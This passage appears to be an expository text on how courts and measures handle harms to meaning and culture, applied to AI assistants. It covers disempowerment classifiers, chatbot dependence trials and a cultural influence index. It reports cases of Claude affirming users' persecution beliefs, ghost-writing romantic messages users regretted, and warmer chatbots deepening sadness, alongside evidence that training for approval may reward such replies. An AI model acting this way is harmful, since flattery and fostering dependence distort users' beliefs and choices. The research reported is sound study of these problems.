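In 2012, the state's planning authorities approved an extension of the Warkworth mine towards Bulga, a village in the same valley. A residents' association appealed to the Land and Environment Court. In April 2013, the chief judge, Brian Preston, refused permission for the extension in *Bulga Milbrodale Progress Association v Minister for Planning*. Albrecht had given expert evidence on solastalgia, and residents had described what the loss of familiar land would mean to them. The judge accepted that the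 mine would worsen their loss of a sense of place.

The court could take solastalgia into account under existing planning law, which required anyone deciding on a development to consider its social impacts in the area. Distress about a changed landscape could count as one of those impacts, and the residents did not have to prove that anyone had a diagnosable illness. Because the mining company wanted permission for something it had not yet done, the court could weigh likely harm without requiring proof that harm had already occurred.

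But the judge also considered noise, dust and the loss of rare woodland, and he found the company's estimate of the economic benefits unconvincing, so it is impossible to say whether he would have refused permission because of the distress alone. He could also describe the harm as a loss of a sense of place, which any villager would understand without having heard of solastalgia.

The villagers' victory did not last. An appeal court upheld the judgment in 2014, but the state government had changed its planning policy to give more weight to the value of the coal. The government later reversed that change, but the company reapplied and received permission in 2015. A duty to consider a harm lets people put it on the record, but doesn't guarantee that the next decision-maker will give it the same weight.

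### Why some concerns harden and others soften

Sustainability did much better than any of these four concepts. Swierstra points out that it gradually became a firm criterion for engineers, while the complaint that something was "unnatural" lost force. Being unnatural once counted as a clear harm, but few officials would now reject a food product merely because somebody called it unnatural.

Swierstra doesn't explain in detail why the two concerns changed places. One plausible reason is that scientists could measure things like tonnes of carbon dioxide or the number of fish left in a sea, and could often trace changes in them to particular industries, while nobody found a similar measure of unnaturalness. But measurement can't be the whole explanation, since people also stopped agreeing that unnatural things were bad.

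When a concern lost its force in law, that was sometimes an improvement. Swierstra notes that some cultures treat homosexuality as a grave public harm and others as a private matter, and people who condemned it often called it unnatural. In fifty years, people may see today's worry about letters that all sound alike as a warning that governments ignored, or as a fear like the old one about unnatural food.

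### What carries over to AI

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and each had its own politics, but they show that the law can protect something without measuring it directly. The Human Rights Committee examined the timing of sea walls, and UNESCO asks whether a state has an inventory. The cases also show that someone can have a duty to respond to a harm they didn't cause. A legislature can therefore sometimes relax the causal link, one of the seven tests for a harm concept, provided that it doesn't also want to punish anyone.

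One important difference between AI and these cases is that people often choose to use an AI assistant, whereas the islanders did not choose the rising sea and the villagers did not choose the mine. Swierstra observes that when technology affects needs such as friendship and self-development, the person affected is usually partly a "co-culprit". In the invented country, a singer who stopped going to choir because he preferred an evening with the assistant could hardly complain as the islanders did. The conductor and the singers who wanted to carry on have a better case, because they did not make that choice.

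The other difference is that AI may affect everybody. The islanders were a minority whose culture depended on particular islands, so the Committee could tell who had lost what. If a whole country's writing becomes more alike, no minority has lost its culture to a majority, and Article 27 doesn't obviously apply. Article 27 would be more relevant if an AI assistant kept replacing a small minority's language with the language of the capital, especially if the government required people to use the assistant for official business.

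Bulga's residents also had a hearing because the mine needed permission. Most AI products don't need permission before people start using them, so the conductor had no chance to object while her choir still existed. A government could create that chance when it buys AI itself. Before a ministry put the assistant in every school, for instance, the government could require it to publish an assessment of the social impacts and hear from music teachers, who might know which school choirs were already short of singers.

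## Can harms to meaning and culture be measured?

A ministry required to assess the social impact of putting an AI assistant in every school could easily count school choirs. Counting the pupils who had become emotionally dependent on the assistant would be much harder, because nobody can observe dependence directly and people disagree about what it is. Social scientists have long had the same trouble measuring concepts such as democracy and ideology.

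### From a concept to a score

In 2001, the political scientists Adcock and Collier described measurement as a process with four levels. Researchers begin with a broad concept, which includes everything people mean by a word. They narrow it to a precise definition, choose indicators that fit the definition, and apply these to cases to get scores. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts this framework to generative AI. Each level can introduce its own errors, as the example of emotional dependence shows.

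| Level | Example | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad concept | Everything people mean by depending emotionally on a chatbot | A psychologist may have distress in mind, and a parent may be thinking of neglected friends |
| Precise definition | Feeling distressed without the chatbot and feeling a need for it | It leaves out a contented user who has dropped all her friends |
| Indicators | Answers to a questionnaire | Users who are ashamed may play down their feelings |
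| Scores | An average of 1.5 out of 5 for a group of volunteers | The volunteers may be unusual, and the average can hide a few people in serious trouble |

Wallach and colleagues want researchers to separate arguments about how to define a concept from arguments about the instrument used to measure it, such as a questionnaire or a program that sorts text. That way, a choir conductor who couldn't check the software can still say whether a definition of dependence misses something important. They complain that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test. For example, two popular tests for stereotypes in AI relied on paid online workers but never defined a stereotype precisely, so the workers had to use their own ideas. They may have disagreed about whether a true generalisation about a group counts.

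A measure is valid to the extent that it measures what its users think it measures. Wallach and colleagues suggest several ways to check this. Scores should be similar to those from other good measures of the same thing and different from those for other things. If a dependence score only rose and fell with hours of use, researchers could count the hours instead. They should also ask how the measuring itself will affect people. No single check is enough, and a measure that works for research may be unsuitable for deciding whom to fine.

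The experts' severity scale for AI risks failed at the second level because it did not include lost purpose. More experts or better statistics would not have corrected that omission.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure disempowerment in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit, but this study is about individual users rather than humanity's influence over its institutions.

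One paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into giving nature less weight than she really thinks it deserves, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

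Chat transcripts rarely reveal a person's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which the AI could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or actions that involve values, such as writing to an ex-partner. This potential does not necessarily lead to harm. They point out that doctors have the same kind of potential, because patients depend on them for both information and prescriptions, yet most patients benefit from seeing a doctor.

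The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable Claude model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of disempowerment potential. It also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability.

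| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% |

The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer than the first, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. If there were 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate for any topic, and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

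In some examples, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, users regretted sending romantic messages that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The exact rates deserve less confidence than the examples. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would fail it only when the right answer was "severe", which is very rare in ordinary conversations. The test conversations may well have included a larger share of severe cases, which would make the result more impressive, but agreement within one level is still little evidence that the classifier can tell moderate cases from severe ones.

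Rare events are also hard to count accurately. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure for distorted beliefs. The filter erred in the other direction, removing about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates.

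The classifier sometimes mislabelled conversations. In a sizeable group of those it flagged as showing users treating the AI as an authority, users did the opposite and made Claude call them "Master".

Even a perfect classifier would miss evidence that lies outside the conversation. In the invented country, the woman who can't decide whether to change jobs might ask the assistant one sensible question about pensions on Monday and another about commuting on Tuesday. Each conversation would look harmless, and only the whole series would show that she no longer decides anything alone. A user may also regret a message without telling the AI. Sharma and colleagues therefore think they have probably underestimated actual disempowerment, although false alarms would inflate the estimate.

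Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over time. Claude may have become more disempowering, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or, because rating is optional, a different kind of user may have started leaving ratings.

Their definition also has limits. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if it affects someone's ability to see the world accurately or act on their values, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars isn't disempowered. The definition also doesn't cover a woman who values friendship and understands her situation perfectly but has no friends nearby, or a singer whose choir has closed. A very low rate of disempowerment would not show that either of them was all right.

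### Trials of emotional dependence

Unlike a study of separate conversations, an experiment can follow the same person for weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

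Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, problematic use of the chatbot and emotional dependence on it. The dependence scale ran from 1 to 5 and covered distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier at the end than those free to choose their own, but slightly less dependent. The lower dependence is surprising if one expects intimate conversation to cause dependence. Among people who used the chatbot for longer each day, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence. Fang and colleagues wonder whether some users relied on the chatbot more for decisions than for comfort. If so, a scale meant to measure emotional dependence may partly measure something closer to Krook's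 decline of autonomy.

The most widely relevant result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent at the end. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so it may not have caused these differences. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose marriage ended in the second week might have become lonelier and so talked to the chatbot more.

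On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. The trial first measured dependence after a week of use, so it missed any dependence that developed in the first few days. Participants used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, far less than someone who talks to it all evening.

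A later and larger pair of trials helps with some of these problems. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted one model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version each, every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 to have a single conversation and return a month later.

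Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking something from wanting it. A smoker may want a cigarette as much as ever but enjoy it less. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month people became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. People also felt less understood by the AI over time. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

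This is better evidence about dependence than a single score, because it shows wanting and liking moving in different directions. It doesn't show that most participants became seriously dependent, and a lack of benefit is different from harm. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and some of it may have been ordinary sadness at saying goodbye.

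A study's conclusions also depend heavily on the comparison it uses. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a three-week trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. A researcher who had studied only the companion might have found a habit and attributed it to the companion's human-like qualities.

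None of these trials lasted as long as the five years in the hypothetical country. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. A choir might lose its singers through the same drop in contact. This link doesn't by itself prove that AI companions cause such losses.

### An index of human influence over culture

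A dependence score belongs to a person, but a culture has no mood to report on a questionnaire. Sahoo proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index for a whole country or region. It has four sub-scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Production is the share of people's attention that goes to human-made culture, with each field, such as music or news, weighted by its importance.
- Selection is the share of decisions about what to recommend or publish that people meaningfully oversee, weighted by each channel's reach.
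- Participation is the time people spend interacting with other people, divided by the time they spend interacting with either people or AI.
- Diversity compares the variety of AI-made culture with the variety of human-made culture. It is 1 if AI's output is at least as varied.

The index multiplies each sub-score by a weight and adds the results. Citizens' assemblies would choose the weights, which add up to 1. Suppose an assembly in the invented country weights all four sub-scores equally.

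| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Selection | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Participation | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Diversity | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Index | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The index hasn't moved, although human production has fallen by a quarter. The gain in diversity has cancelled it out exactly.

To guard against this, Sahoo's proposal requires the regulator to hold a review if any sub-score falls by more than a set number of percentage points within 12 months. The companies that deployed the AI bear the burden of proof. With a limit of 10 points, the 20-point fall in production would trigger a review regardless of the total. The sub-scores are therefore much more useful than the index, which mainly provides a single number to publicize.

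The safeguard would miss a slower decline. If production fell by 5 points a year for four years, it would reach the same 0.60 without triggering a review. A second limit on the total fall over ten years would catch this, but somebody would have to choose that limit too.

The weights are also a matter of judgement. If production counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, the index would fall from 0.76 to 0.72. If diversity counted for 40% instead, it would rise from 0.74 to 0.78. The assembly's priorities would therefore determine whether the index showed a decline or an improvement over the same two years. Sahoo sees this as a reason to let citizens choose the weights in public. That makes the choice more legitimate, but it doesn't make the index better at detecting a harm that the assembly gave little weight.

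The weights inside a sub-score can even prevent the safeguard from triggering a review. Suppose production covers only songs and news, with equal weights. If AI's share of attention rises from 30% to 70% for songs and stays at 10% for news, production falls from 0.80 to 0.60. If the assembly had given songs a weight of only 20%, production would have fallen by 8 points, from 0.86 to 0.78, which would not trigger a review.

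The rise in diversity may not be an improvement either. Sahoo measures variety with Shannon entropy, which is higher when culture is spread more evenly over more kinds. Suppose human culture starts with an entropy of 2.00 and AI's output has 1.40, for a score of 1.40/2.00, or 0.70. If people then copy the AI's style until human culture falls to 1.56, the score rises to 0.90, although AI's output is no more varied than before. Sahoo would also set a minimum diversity score, and acknowledges that the citizens' assemblies would have to recalibrate it if AI made human culture less varied. Officials could avoid much of the problem by comparing each year's AI output with a fixed sample of culture from before the assistant arrived.

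Participation has a similar flaw because it is a ratio. A man who spends nine hours a week with friends and one with the assistant scores 0.90. If he halves both, his score stays the same, even though he sees his friends half as much. Someone who speaks only to a shopkeeper and never uses the assistant gets the maximum score of 1.

The index measures how much cultural work people do themselves, but Sahoo's definition of memetic capture also requires that culture has stopped serving people. A country whose officials write all its propaganda without AI could therefore score very well, while a community that used AI to revive its dying language might score badly.

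### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. A school can raise its exam results by teaching better or by discouraging weak pupils from taking the exam.

Sahoo's selection score would be easy to distort in this way. Human oversight counts only if people can overrule the algorithm and do so more often than some minimum rate. An editor who thought the algorithm's choices were excellent would still have to reject some to keep her employer above the minimum. A company could likewise raise its diversity score by generating thousands of songs in neglected styles, even if nobody ever heard them.

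The way developers train AI already provides some evidence of this danger. Developers often treat people's ratings of answers as a sign of how helpful the answers are. But Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Kirk and colleagues found that early ratings overestimate how engaging people will later find a relationship-seeking AI. A developer that trained only for approval might therefore make its product more disempowering without meaning to.

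It is less clear whether this happens in practice. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic trained to predict which answers are helpful, honest and harmless. They used it to choose among answers to 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing this way neither increased nor reduced such replies by much, so the test did not show training for approval to be either notably harmful or protective.

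Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, make a broader case against relying on numbers. Like Swierstra, they observe that assessments tend to favour impacts that are easy to count. A scale for something like human rights still depends on the judgement of whoever fills it in, and the number can make that judgement look more objective than it is. Numbers also remove context. A widower who has found some comfort and a teenager who has stopped going to school may both score 4 for dependence. It is also impossible to design a metric for a harm that nobody has thought of yet.

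Measuring can also intrude on people, as the monitoring in China's draft chatbot rules would have done. To calculate the participation score, Sahoo would supplement surveys with device records of how long people interact with each other and with AI, though with privacy protections.

These are good reasons not to rely on numbers alone, but they don't justify doing without numbers. An official who refuses to count dependent users still has to decide how much money to spend on helping them, and she will have to guess whether there are 500 or 500,000. A company that would rather do nothing may find it easier to dismiss a handful of stories than a well-run survey. Goodhart's law is mostly a problem once rewards or penalties depend on a score, so governments could publish several measures for research before attaching fines to any of them.

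### Evidence without scores

Kieslich and colleagues propose asking people to write stories about how AI might affect them. Participants should include ordinary users and marginalised groups as well as experts. Organisers first explain what the technology can do and where it is heading. Participants then write their stories, and organisers can ask them which values are at stake and what might prevent the harm. Researchers look for common themes in the stories and can count how often each one appears.

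This method is good at finding harms that nobody has listed. In the invented country, a singer might write about a town where nobody knows the words to the funeral songs any more, and an official who had been counting clubs might realise that she should have counted songs too. But a story about the future is evidence of what people fear or value, not of what will happen. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions can bias the stories, that the method can be expensive, and that some groups may be unable or unwilling to take part.

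Sahoo also allows for values that are hard to quantify. Members of a community would write their own assessment with an independent facilitator, and regulators would have to document a response. This resembles the Torres Strait case, in which the islanders' descriptions of their graves and gardens persuaded a committee that had no cultural index.

Researchers can study harm that has already happened through people's own descriptions of it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a participant describes being sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". She might score high on a dependence scale, but her remark suggests that her reliance on the chatbot may be a symptom of her loneliness rather than its cause. Limiting her daily use could leave her with nobody to confide in. A survey could find out how many other users feel the same way, which her remark can't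 show.

Researchers could do the same with the conductor. From a questionnaire, they would learn that she talks to the assistant every evening and that she would miss it if it were gone. An interviewer could ask what she talks about. If she is using it to arrange the old choir's songs for four voices, because four of her singers have agreed to come back, her high score on the questionnaire would mean something different.
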